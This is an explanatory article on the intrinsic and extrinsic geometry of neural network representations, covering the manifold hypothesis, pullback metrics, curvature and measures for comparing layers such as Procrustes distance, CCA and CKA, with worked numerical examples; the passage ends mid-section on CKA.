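# Intrinsic and extrinsic geometry of neural representations, and what comparisons of embeddings miss

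## Activations as points in a space, and two ways to measure distance between them

An artificial neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. Over many inputs, a layer's activations form a shape in a space with many dimensions. Representational geometry is the study of these shapes. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience use it to compare networks with each other and with brains.

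Any such shape has two geometries. The extrinsic geometry is how the shape sits in the surrounding space, including where its points lie, how far apart they are in a straight line, and how the shape bends. The intrinsic geometry consists of the lengths, angles and distances measured along the shape itself. Most standard methods for comparing networks measure extrinsic geometry, but some researchers argue that intrinsic geometry is a better guide to what a network computes.

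### From activations to shapes

If a layer has three units, a picture of an arrow might produce activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. A layer with 4,096 units has a 4,096-dimensional space. This space is called the layer's activation space, or "state space" in many papers. A thousand pictures give a cloud of a thousand points. Neuroscientists plot brain recordings in the same way, with one axis for each neuron.

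If the arrow turns by half a degree, the activations change slightly, so the point moves slightly. As the arrow keeps turning, the point traces a curve, and after a full turn the picture is the same as at the start, so the curve closes into a loop. If the arrow can also grow and shrink, the points fill out a surface. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat from close enough. The smoothly varying set of pictures is the input manifold, and its dimension is the number of independent ways the pictures can vary. A representation is the map from inputs to points in activation space, together with the shape those points form.

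### The manifold hypothesis

With the arrow, the experimenter built the input manifold and knows its coordinates. Photographs and sentences come with no such coordinates, and that they lie near a manifold at all is an assumption, called the manifold hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013). A photograph of a teapot may have a million pixels, but if only the lamp and the camera move, a few numbers determine the whole picture. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* gives an algorithm that decides whether a manifold fits a sample to within a given error, with limits on the manifold's dimension, its volume and how sharply it bends. The limits are needed because a long enough curve can pass through any finite set of points.

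Schulte and Rügamer (2026) acknowledge in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the extent to which the manifold hypothesis holds is still debated. For images, the evidence they cite favours several disconnected manifolds, one for each class of object and not all of the same dimension. The hypothesis is harder to apply to text. A language model reads tokens (words or fragments of words) from a finite list, and a finite set of points strictly has dimension zero, so any curve or surface through them is an idealisation.

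The idealisation can also fail a statistical test. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the first layer of four open language models, where each token has a fixed point. They counted how many other tokens lie within a radius r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension d, the count grows roughly as r to the power d, so plotting log count against log r should give a straight line with slope d. In all four models, the slope changed abruptly around many tokens, by more than chance would explain. The points around such a token either do not form a manifold or form one that bends very sharply. The test covers single tokens, not the activations that a whole sentence produces deeper in the network.

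For those deeper layers, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 15 to 22 dimensions, in activation spaces that have 768 to 2,048. Schulte and Rügamer give a reason to be careful with such numbers. In nearly all standard networks, each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, so it cannot spread a curve out into a surface or otherwise raise the true dimension of the activations. Yet the usual estimators, which use distances between near neighbours, show the dimension rising through the early layers of both vision and language models. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the activations spread over the directions of the space.

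Intrinsic geometry depends on the manifold hypothesis because we can measure distance along a shape only if there is a shape. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, call the hypothesis widely accepted and take it as a premise. The premise is safe in experiments with arrows, angles or positions on a grid, since the researcher chose inputs that form a manifold. For natural images and text, it remains an assumption. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest partly avoiding this problem by studying a low-dimensional slice of the inputs, such as the blends between a few chosen examples.

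### Two distances on a ring

Suppose that a layer places the pictures of the arrow on a perfect circle of radius 1, so that the angle θ, in radians, goes to the point (cos θ, sin θ). Two arrows whose directions differ by an angle Δ, up to half a turn, are then

- 2 sin(Δ/2) apart in a straight line, and
- Δ apart along the ring.

The activations for arrows that point in opposite directions are 2 apart in a straight line and π, or about 3.14, apart along the ring. The two distances are nearly equal when the arrows point in similar directions. At a difference of 10 degrees, they are 0.1743 and 0.1745. The straight line between opposite points runs through the centre of the ring, where no picture of the arrow produces the activations, while the route along the ring passes only through activations that some arrow produces.

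On a ring this clean, both distances rank all pairs of arrows in the same order, so the choice between them matters little. It matters more when the loop also bends through additional dimensions, because two points can then be far apart along the loop but very close in a straight line.

Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024), in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, analysed the activity of up to 50,000 neurons at a time while mice looked at pictures rotated to random angles. The responses ought to form a loop. The researchers grew a neighbourhood around every point and recorded which holes in the resulting shape persisted over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes. When they measured distances along the shape, they found a single loop for every kind of picture, apart from one low-contrast presentation that gave two. When they used straight-line distances, the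 same data mostly gave three or more holes and no consistent shape. Finding the loop also required on the order of 1,000 neurons and more than 60 different angles.

A recording contains only points, so Beshkov and colleagues had to approximate the distance along the shape. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. One false link across a gap creates a short cut, and Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), who use a similar approximation in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, warn that such short cuts can cause enormous errors. Researchers have the equations of an artificial network, so they can instead compute the pullback metric, a matrix at each input that gives the length of every small step along the shape.

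### Rolling up a sheet of paper

The straight-line distance between two points on the ring differs from the distance along the ring. Bending a sheet of paper can change the straight-line distance between two points on it without changing the distance along the paper.

Two dots lie π apart at the same height on a flat sheet 2π wide and 2 high. When the sheet is rolled into a tube of radius 1, with its side edges just short of touching, the dots end up on opposite sides. They are now 2 apart in a straight line through the hollow middle, but an ant walking along the sheet from one to the other still travels π. The change is larger for two dots at the same height on the left and right edges. They start 2π apart and end up almost in contact, but the ant still has to walk 2π between them.

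Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino write the example as two maps from the same inputs. An input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One map lays the inputs out flat, at (πx₁, x₂, 0), and the other rolls them up, at (cos πx₁, sin πx₁, x₂). If x₁ increases by a small amount δ, the flat point moves by πδ. The rolled point moves through an angle of πδ on a circle of radius 1, which is also a length of πδ. A step in x₂ has the same length in both maps and is at right angles to a step in x₁. So rolling the sheet preserves the length of every line drawn on it and the angle at which any two lines cross. A map that preserves all lengths along the shape is called an isometry.

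The activations of two layers could form these two shapes. Their intrinsic geometry would be identical, but most straight-line distances would differ even after the best possible rotation. The Swiss roll, a sheet wound into a spiral, is the usual textbook example. Stretching a rubber sheet, by contrast, changes the distances the ant walks.

### Topology, intrinsic geometry and extrinsic geometry

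Gluing the edges of the tube together would let the ant walk around it and return to its starting point without turning, which is impossible on a flat sheet. This changes the sheet's topology, which is more basic than length and is the coarsest of three levels at which one can describe a shape. Topology covers the properties that survive any bending and stretching without tearing or gluing. These include how many pieces the shape has, whether it has holes, and which points neighbour which. Beshkov and colleagues contrast a frisbee with a hula hoop, which are each in one piece but differ in topology because only the hoop has a hole.

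Intrinsic geometry is finer than topology. Bending a shape preserves its intrinsic geometry but stretching does not, so intrinsic geometry distinguishes a small hoop from a large one, and an evenly spaced ring of angles from a ring on which the angles near north take up half the circumference. Extrinsic geometry is finer still, and only shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole shape preserves it. The positions of all the points on a continuous shape determine the lengths along it, and those lengths determine its topology, but the lengths alone do not determine the positions, as the rolled paper shows.

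The three levels can give different results for the same set of activations. Modell and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, represents the years 1900 to 1999. They took the part of one middle layer's activations that carries the year, which a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into separate features) had isolated.

| Level | What Modell and colleagues found for the years 1900–1999 |
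|---|---|
| Topology | The years lie along a curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 |
| Intrinsic geometry | Distances along the curve are not proportional to the number of years between two dates; they fit a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of 0.99 |
| Extrinsic geometry | The curve weaves through several dimensions, although a straight line would be enough to keep the years in order |

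The scale is the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, which makes the step from 1998 to 1999 nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues tried this scale after an evenly spaced one had failed, so the 0.99 is a good fit to data they already had, not a successful prediction. Both scales put the years in the same order, so a purely topological comparison could not have distinguished an even timeline from one that gives most of its length to recent decades.

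### Comparing networks

Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. Training starts from random weights, so two runs with different starting weights end with different weights, even with the same architecture and data. Whether the two runs found the same solution matters in practice, because networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on new ones. Researchers also compare networks with different architectures, and the comparisons have become large. The ReSi benchmark covers 14 architectures with ten training runs each, on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses it to test its own method against 24 earlier measures.

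Neuroscientists also use distances to test whether a model processes pictures or words the way a brain region does. No unit in the model corresponds to a particular neuron, so they can't compare the two systems axis by axis. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the common solution, which is to show both systems the same stimuli, tabulate the distances between the responses within each system, and compare the two tables.

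Such comparisons leave open which properties of the shape should count. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out that different measures often give conflicting results on the same systems. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) suggest that much of the geometry may be an accident of the individual brain or training run. They argue that if two layers serve the same purpose, stimuli that are neighbours in one should be neighbours in the other, but the exact size of the large distances may mean little. On that view, a description close to topology could be enough. The timeline in GPT-2 small is a reason to doubt this, because a description that keeps only the order of the years loses their uneven spacing, which may affect what the model does with them.

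The question is when to treat two representations as the same if we want to describe what a network computes. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino argue that the standard measures can give nearly identical scores to networks that compute in fundamentally different ways, because these measures compare extrinsic geometry. In their view, intrinsic geometry reflects the computation more closely, so a measure based on it will tell such networks apart.

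A test of this claim needs networks on which the two kinds of measure disagree, and an independent way to tell which of those networks compute alike. Without the latter, the disagreement could count in favour of either measure. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino themselves list the relation between intrinsic geometry and a network's outputs as an open question.

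## The pullback metric: lengths and angles along a representation

The pullback metric is a matrix calculated from a network's derivatives at each input. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, point out that this matrix fully determines the intrinsic geometry, including path lengths, angles, areas and one kind of curvature.

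### From a small change to a matrix

Suppose a layer has three units and the arrow can turn and grow. At one picture, the activations change at rates of 2, 1 and 2 per radian of turning, and 0, 3 and 4 per centimetre of growth. These six rates form the Jacobian J, with one column for turning and one for growing. Multiplying J by a small change in the arrow's angle and length gives the change in the activations. Turning the arrow by 0.01 radians moves them by (0.02, 0.01, 0.02), a step of length 0.03. Growing it by 0.01 centimetres moves them by (0, 0.03, 0.04), a step of length 0.05.

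Lengths and angles in activation space both come from the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. The dot product of two different vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If u and v are two small changes in the picture, the dot product of their images in the layer is

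- (Ju) · (Jv) = uᵀJᵀJv = uᵀGv, where G = JᵀJ.

So G turns any two small changes in the input into the dot product of their effects on the layer. Mathematicians describe this as pulling the dot product back from activation space to the inputs. The size of G depends on the number of input coordinates and not on the number of units, so it would still be a 2 × 2 matrix if the layer had 4,096 units. In the example it is:

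| | Turning | Growing |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 9 | 11 |
| Growing | 11 | 25 |

The diagonal entries are squared stretches. The 9 means that the activations move 3 units per radian of turning, and the 25 means that they move 5 units per centimetre of growth. The off-diagonal entry, 11, is the dot product of the two columns of J. Dividing it by 3 × 5 gives 0.73, the cosine of the angle between the directions in which turning and growth move the activations, so that angle is about 43 degrees. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, interpret this entry as a local correlation. The two variables move the activations at right angles to each other when it is zero, and affect the layer similarly when it is large.

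The determinant is 9 × 25 − 11² = 104, and its square root, about 10.2, is the volume element. A small square patch of pictures, measured in radians and centimetres, becomes a parallelogram with 10.2 times the area. If the same two stretches were at right angles, the factor would be 15.

All these entries depend on the units of the input coordinates. If the researcher measures turning in degrees, the 9 becomes 0.0027, although the layer has not changed. In general, if K is the Jacobian that converts small changes in the new coordinates into the old ones, the new matrix is KᵀGK, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show. Lengths stay the same because the numbers describing each step change in the opposite way. Two networks' matrices can therefore be compared only if both use the same coordinates.

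*Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a network with a single hidden layer, G is an average over the hidden units. A unit with input weights w contributes the matrix wwᵀ, multiplied by the squared slope of its activation function at the given input. So each unit stretches the inputs only along the direction of its own weights, most where its activation function is steep and hardly at all where it is flat.

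### Through several layers

In a deep network, the Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians. With two layers, G = J₁ᵀ(J₂ᵀJ₂)J₁, so one can pull the dot product in the second layer back to the first, and then pull the result back to the input. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) traces pullback metrics to Gauss and lists only a few uses in machine learning, mostly in models that generate data from a few hidden variables.

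*Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks* (Hauser and Ray, 2017) is an early application of the pullback metric to feedforward networks. In their view, the data manifold stays the same from layer to layer and only its coordinates change, until a flat boundary can separate the classes. They trained networks with two units per layer to separate points on interlocking spirals. They used the ordinary dot product as the metric on the last hidden layer and pulled it back one layer at a time. They drew the regions within a fixed small distance of several chosen points, measured by this metric. These regions are circles in the last hidden layer but ellipses of varying shape in the earlier layers. The ellipses are narrow in the directions where a small change has a large effect on the last hidden layer.

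With two units per layer, every step can be a change of coordinates on the same plane. Most networks change width from layer to layer, so Hauser and Ray take the manifold's dimension to be that of the narrowest layer. They also require the Jacobian to have the same rank everywhere.

Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, showed that before training, a very wide layer with random weights multiplies the metric at each input by a single number, so it preserves angles. For a single infinitely wide layer, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that this holds except in the direction pointing straight away from the origin, which the layer can stretch by a different factor.

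### Path lengths and geodesics

G gives the length of a small step, and adding up small steps gives the length of a path. If p(t) is a path through the inputs as t runs from 0 to 1, and p′(t) is its rate of change, its length in the layer is

- L = ∫ √(p′(t)ᵀ G p′(t)) dt, with G evaluated at p(t).

With one input coordinate, such as the arrow's direction, the length is the integral of √G. On the perfect ring from the previous section, G = 1 at every angle, so the length between two directions is the angle between them. Pellegrino and Chadwick used the same integral to draw grid lines on the inputs of a three-unit network trained to classify angles, and the stretching was strongest near the class boundaries.

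With two or more input coordinates, many paths connect the same two inputs. The geodesic distance between the inputs is the length of the shortest path or, if no path is shortest, the limit that the lengths of ever shorter paths approach. A geodesic is a path whose sufficiently short segments are each the shortest route between their endpoints. A geodesic between two inputs can still be longer than the geodesic distance, because a completely different path may be shorter. Having to rule out such paths makes the distance much harder to compute than G, which needs only derivatives at one input.

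### When the matrix loses rank

If some change in the input has no effect on the layer, G assigns it length zero, so G loses rank and its determinant is zero. This always happens when the inputs vary in more dimensions than the layer has units. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, give the example of a linear layer with three inputs and two units, whose weights are (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 5). Changing the input by (8, 1, −5) changes the first unit by 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 and the second by 24 + 1 − 25 = 0. All inputs on a line in that direction therefore produce the same activations, and the distance between any two of them is zero.

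Benfenati and Marta's remedy is to merge inputs at distance zero into one point. They prove that the merged points form a smooth manifold when the layers are smooth and their weight matrices have full rank. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues explain that one can still define a volume element on this manifold as the square root of the product of G's non-zero eigenvalues (the squared stretches along its principal directions). For the linear layer above, this is √90, or about 9.5. The original theory excluded ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have a kink. A later part, *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), extends the theory to layers that are only piecewise differentiable.

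Rank can also drop at isolated inputs, where a layer folds its input manifold. A unit that computes the sine of the arrow's angle has G = cos²θ, which is zero at 90 degrees. The angles 80 and 100 degrees produce the same activation, 0.985, but the distance between them according to G is about 0.03, because the activation rises to 1 and falls back between them. So a layer can give two different inputs the same activations even when the distance between them according to G is above zero. This also happens in one version of the rolled-up sheet, where Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino wind it around the same tube many times, so that distant parts of the sheet coincide but G does not change.

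Methods that compare metrics usually require full rank because they divide one stretch by another. Recurrent networks, which update their activations over time, can violate this requirement even in simple cases. Pellegrino and Chadwick note that before such a network has received any input, its state is the same for every possible input, so all entries of G that involve the input are zero.

### Two tori with different geometry

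A torus is the topological shape that two independent angles form, because each angle returns to its start after a full turn. Two layers could represent the same angles a and b as two different tori. The first layer has four units and uses one circle for each angle, with activations (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b). Brandon and colleagues use this shape as the set of inputs in several of their experiments. The second layer has three units and forms a doughnut, with activations ((2 + cos b) cos a, (2 + cos b) sin a, sin b). The angle a goes around the hole, at an average distance of 2 from the axis, and b goes around a tube of radius 1.

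In the first layer, a small change in a moves the activations in the direction (−sin a, cos a, 0, 0), and a small change in b moves them in the direction (0, 0, −sin b, cos b). Both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so G is the identity matrix everywhere. In the doughnut, the stretch for b is also 1, but the stretch for a is 2 + cos b, the distance from the axis. It is 3 on the outer equator (b = 0) and 1 on the inner equator (b = π).

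| | Four-unit torus | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|
| G | diag(1, 1) | diag((2 + cos b)², 1) |
| Length of a full turn of a at b = 0 | 2π | 6π |
| Length of a full turn of a at b = π | 2π | 2π |
| Volume element | 1 | 2 + cos b |
| Total area | 4π², about 39.5 | 8π², about 79.0 |
| Gaussian curvature | 0 everywhere | 1/3 on the outer equator, −1 on the inner one |

The distances between particular inputs differ too. If two inputs have b = 0 and values of a that are half a turn apart, the distance between them on the first torus is π, or 3.14. On the doughnut they lie on opposite sides of the outer equator, and the path along the equator is a geodesic of length 3π, or 9.42. A shorter path goes 135 degrees around the tube towards the hole, then half-way around the hole, then back out. Its length is 8.77, and cutting its corners would shorten it further.

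The two shapes have the same topology, since each point on one corresponds to the point with the same angles on the other. They are not isometric, because their total areas differ. Shrinking the doughnut could make the areas equal, but the shapes would still not match, because their curvatures differ in a way that rescaling cannot remove.

### The curvature that bending cannot change

At each point of a surface in three dimensions, the directions in which the surface bends most and least are at right angles. The curvature in each direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that matches the bend, and the two curvatures have opposite signs if the surface bends in opposite ways. The Gaussian curvature is their product. On the outer equator of the doughnut, the circles have radii 3 and 1 and bend the same way, so the Gaussian curvature is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. On the inner equator, both circles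 have radius 1 but bend in opposite directions, so it is −1. A cylinder bends around its axis but is straight along it, so its Gaussian curvature is zero, the same as that of a flat sheet.

This definition uses the way the surface bends in the surrounding space, so one would expect the result to be extrinsic. Gauss proved in 1827 that it is intrinsic. One can calculate the product from the metric alone, although the metric does not determine the two curvatures separately. For a metric of the form diag(f(b)², 1), the formula is

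- K = −f″(b) / f(b), where f″ is the second derivative of f.

For the doughnut, f(b) = 2 + cos b, so K = cos b / (2 + cos b). This gives 1/3 at b = 0 and −1 at b = π, as before. For the four-unit torus, f is constant, so K is zero.

The ant from the previous section could measure K without leaving the surface. It would mark all the points at a distance of 0.5 from its starting point and measure the loop they form. On a flat sheet, the loop is π long. On the doughnut, it is about 1.4% shorter if the ant starts on the outer equator and about 4% longer if it starts on the inner equator. Bending without stretching changes neither the radius nor the length of the loop, so it cannot turn the doughnut into the flat four-unit torus. The flat torus also needs its fourth unit, because any smooth closed surface in three dimensions has positive curvature somewhere.

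A metric whose entries vary is not necessarily curved. Benfenati and Marta give the example of polar coordinates on a flat plane, where G = diag(1, r²). The second entry grows with the distance r from the origin only because a given angle spans a longer arc further out. With f(r) = r, the second derivative of f is zero, and so is the curvature.

If the inputs vary in three or more dimensions, a single number at each point can't fully describe the curvature. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues summarize it with the scalar curvature, which compares the volume of a small ball on the manifold with the volume of a ball of the same radius in flat space. Curvature also depends on derivatives of the metric, which take a lot of computation in a large network, so they mostly work with the volume element.

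### What the metric leaves out

The flat sheet and the cylinder have the same metric but different second fundamental forms, as *Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) explains. This form measures how fast a surface curves away from its tangent plane, the plane that touches it at a given point. On a cylinder of radius 1, it is 1 around the axis and 0 along the axis, while on a flat sheet it is 0 in both directions.

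Amari and colleagues show how to isolate this bending in a network. The first derivative of the activations with respect to an input coordinate gives the direction in which they move as that coordinate changes, and the second derivative gives the rate at which that direction turns. Part of this turning lies within the surface and reflects how the input coordinates run along it. The rest is perpendicular to the surface and is the extrinsic bending. A layer with many units has many perpendicular directions, so the bending is a vector rather than a single number, as *Expected Signature on a Riemannian Manifold and Its Geometric Implications* (2024) explains. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) offers a single measure of extrinsic curvature for manifolds of any dimension, based on how fast the whole tangent space turns from one input to the next.

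For a surface in three dimensions, the metric and the second fundamental form together determine the shape up to a shift, rotation or reflection. The second fundamental form, which is the extrinsic part, can be large even when the intrinsic geometry is flat. The Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity in machine learning, gives an example. It amounts to placing each input in a space with infinitely many dimensions and taking dot products there. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues cite a proof by Burges that kernels depending only on the distance between two inputs have a flat, constant metric. With a kernel width of 1, two inputs 10 units apart remain 10 apart along the shape, but their straight-line distance is less than 1.42 because the kernel places all inputs on a sphere of radius 1.

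Amari and colleagues find that in random networks with large enough weights, each layer lengthens every small step, although the activations cannot leave a bounded region. A short curve of inputs becomes a very long curve in a confined space, so it must bend sharply.

### The same surface with the inputs in different places

So far, "intrinsic geometry" has covered two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether two surfaces, taken on their own, are isometric. The other is whether two networks have the same metric at the same input.

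A third layer uses the four-unit torus but replaces a with a + 0.5 sin a. As a goes through a full turn, so does the new angle, so the activations cover the same flat surface as before. The metric is now diag((1 + 0.5 cos a)², 1). Its first entry is 2.25 at a = 0 and 0.25 at a = π, compared with 1 at both inputs in the original layer. Someone who saw only the two unlabeled clouds of points might notice that their densities differ in some places, but would find the same surface in both. Knowing which input produced each point would also reveal that the third layer separates angles near a = 0 three times as well as angles near a = π, while the original layer separates all angles equally well.

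If two layers have equal metrics at all matched inputs, their surfaces are isometric, at least locally. But isometric surfaces can have different metrics at matched inputs, because the metrics may only become equal after the inputs are relabelled. The curvature at a given input can differ too. For example, two layers could form the same doughnut, with b = 0 on the outer equator in one and on the inner equator in the other. At b = 0, the first entry of G would then be 9 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and the Gaussian curvature would be 1/3 and −1 respectively.

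Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that if the input has two dimensions and the hidden layer has two units, the curvature is zero for any choice of weights, as long as G keeps full rank. Such a layer only changes the coordinates on a plane. Training can therefore change the volume element at every input while the surface stays flat.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare networks on matched inputs. One of their illustrations contrasts a Euclidean plane with what they call a non-Euclidean plane, but the last coordinate in their formula for the second surface is always zero. That surface therefore also lies in a flat plane and has no curvature wherever G has full rank. The two layers differ only in where they place the inputs on that plane.

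The placement of inputs is often more useful for describing a computation, because it determines which inputs the layer separates well. On a curve, placement is almost all there is to know, because any two open curves of the same length are isometric. The logarithmic timeline in GPT-2 small is a fact about placement, so finding it required knowing which year each point on the curve represented.

### Other ways to measure a small step

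G = JᵀJ uses the ordinary dot product in activation space, which counts a change of 0.1 equally in every unit. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* uses the more general form JᵀHJ, where the matrix H weights the directions of that space. Two choices of H are common in work on neural networks.

The Fisher information metric measures a step by how easily it can be detected in noise. In the example with turning and growing, suppose that each unit's response varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first two units and 2 for the third. H then divides each unit's contribution by the variance of its noise. The diagonal entries of G fall from 9 and 25 to 6 and 13, and the off-diagonal entries fall from 11 to 5. Turning and growing are both now harder to detect because each changes the response of the noisy third unit. If the arrow's size is known, any unbiased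 estimate of its direction from a single response has a standard deviation of at least 1/√6, or about 0.41 radians.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give the general definition of the Fisher metric, which applies to any smooth family of probability distributions. For each sample, the log-probability is a function of the parameters, and one can pull the ordinary metric on the real numbers back through it. The Fisher metric is the average of these pullbacks over samples from the distribution. An ordinary hidden layer is deterministic, so a researcher who wants a Fisher metric there has to assume some noise. If the noise is independent and equally strong in all units, the Fisher metric is proportional to the pullback metric JᵀJ.

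The other choice starts from the network's output. *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems* (2026) points out that a network has no unique metric, but a notion of distance between outputs induces one on every earlier layer. The induced metric is H = RᵀΩR, where R is the Jacobian from the layer to the output and Ω is the metric on the outputs. In the running example, suppose the output is the activation of the first unit. Turning changes that unit at a rate of 2 and growing does not change it, so the metric induced on the arrow's angle and size is diag(4, 0). Its rank is 1 rather than 2 because the output does not depend on the arrow's size, even though the layer represents it.

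The two choices can be combined when the outputs are probabilities. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (Ollivier, 2013) gives the Fisher metric as an important example of an output metric and passes it back through the network to the inner units. For a classifier with two classes, the squared length of a small change dp in the probability p is dp²/(p(1 − p)). The same small change is therefore about 3.6 times as long at a probability of 98% as at 50%.

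Nayebi and Ganguli pulled this metric back to the inputs of classifiers and found that it magnifies areas near decision boundaries. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues comment that this is in some sense bound to be true if the network classifies the points correctly, and they study hidden layers instead. The output metric depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, so any two networks that compute the same function have the same output metric, even if their hidden layers work very differently.

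A hidden layer's metric can tell such networks apart, although it also reflects changes that don't affect the output. Brandon and colleagues computed the hidden-layer and output metrics for networks that first have to sort two angles into halves of a circle and then apply a logical rule, such as AND, to the results. The hidden layer's metric was large near the boundary for either angle, while the output metric was large only near the boundaries where the correct answer changes.

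## Measures that compare positions in activation space

To compare two layers, a researcher shows both networks the same inputs and writes each layer's activations as a matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. The units do not correspond and the layers may differ in width, so subtracting one matrix from the other would not give a meaningful comparison. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most of the measures that avoid this problem into two families. Measures in the first family fit the best map between the two sets of units and score how well the mapped activations match. The second family uses a table for each layer comparing every pair of inputs, and then compares the two tables.

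A small example is enough to try both. Suppose two layers, X and Y, have two units each and respond to four arrows as follows:

| Arrow | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| East | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| North | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| West | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| South | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Layer X puts the arrows on a circle of radius 1. Layer Y puts them on an ellipse that is twice as long as it is wide, and turns them by 90 degrees. Each unit's activations already average to zero, so the researcher does not need to subtract the averages first.

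### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one layer:

- d = min ‖X − YQ‖, where Q can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

No search for Q is necessary. The answer depends on the singular values of XᵀY, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. If S is the sum of the singular values, then

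- d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S.

In the example, ‖X‖² is 4 and ‖Y‖² is 10. The rows of XᵀY are (0, 4) and (−2, 0), so the singular values are 4 and 2, and S is 6. This gives d² = 4 + 10 − 12 = 2, so the distance is about 1.41. The best rotation makes north and south coincide in the two layers and leaves east and west each 1 unit from their counterparts.

Part of that mismatch is a difference in overall size. Dividing S by ‖X‖‖Y‖ removes this difference and gives 6/√40, or 0.949. This is the cosine of an angle of 18.4 degrees, and the angle is zero for layers that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the sine of this angle, here 0.316, as their scaled Procrustes distance.

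*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) places these distances in a larger family of shape metrics. The researcher chooses how to preprocess the activations and which transformations to allow. If the only transformation allowed is reordering the units, the distance in the example rises from 1.41 to 3.16. For convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, Williams and colleagues allow rotations across the filters but only shifts across the image.

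If the allowed transformations preserve distances and can be combined and undone, the measure satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Many popular scores violate this inequality. Suppose the Procrustes angle is 10 degrees between networks A and B, 10 degrees between B and C, and 20 degrees between A and C. A score of one minus the cosine gives 0.015 for each 10-degree pair but 0.060 for the 20-degree pair, twice what the inequality allows. With a score of this kind, Williams and colleagues found violations in 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and in about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image classifiers. Such violations can affect later analysis. When they grouped the brain regions into a tree by similarity, the angle and the one-minus-cosine score gave trees that agreed only about 85%.

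### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each of two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations. One can get the same correlations by whitening each layer, or rescaling it so that the activations vary equally in all directions, and then taking singular values as in Procrustes.

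Whitening turns the ellipse in layer Y into a circle, so the CCA score in the example is a perfect 1. CCA ignores every invertible linear map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that any measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single units must do the same, because every such map consists of a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation. They generally prefer measures that ignore rescaling only when it applies equally to the whole layer. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a practical reason for this preference. Batch normalisation, a common operation that shifts and rescales each unit, changes how a network behaves, so it isn't clear that a measure should ignore it.

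CCA also needs many inputs. With only four arrows and three units per layer, almost any two layers would get a perfect score, because a linear map could turn one set of four points into the other. Williams and colleagues propose partial whitening as a compromise between CCA and Procrustes. In their tests on convolutional networks, measures that allowed more flexible alignment needed more inputs before their values settled.

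### CKA, RSA and when they coincide

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) belongs to the second family. In its linear form, it starts from the table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, XXᵀ for one layer and YYᵀ for the other. Centring a table means subtracting values from its rows and columns until each averages to zero. CKA treats each centred table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the activations already average to zero, this is

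- CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

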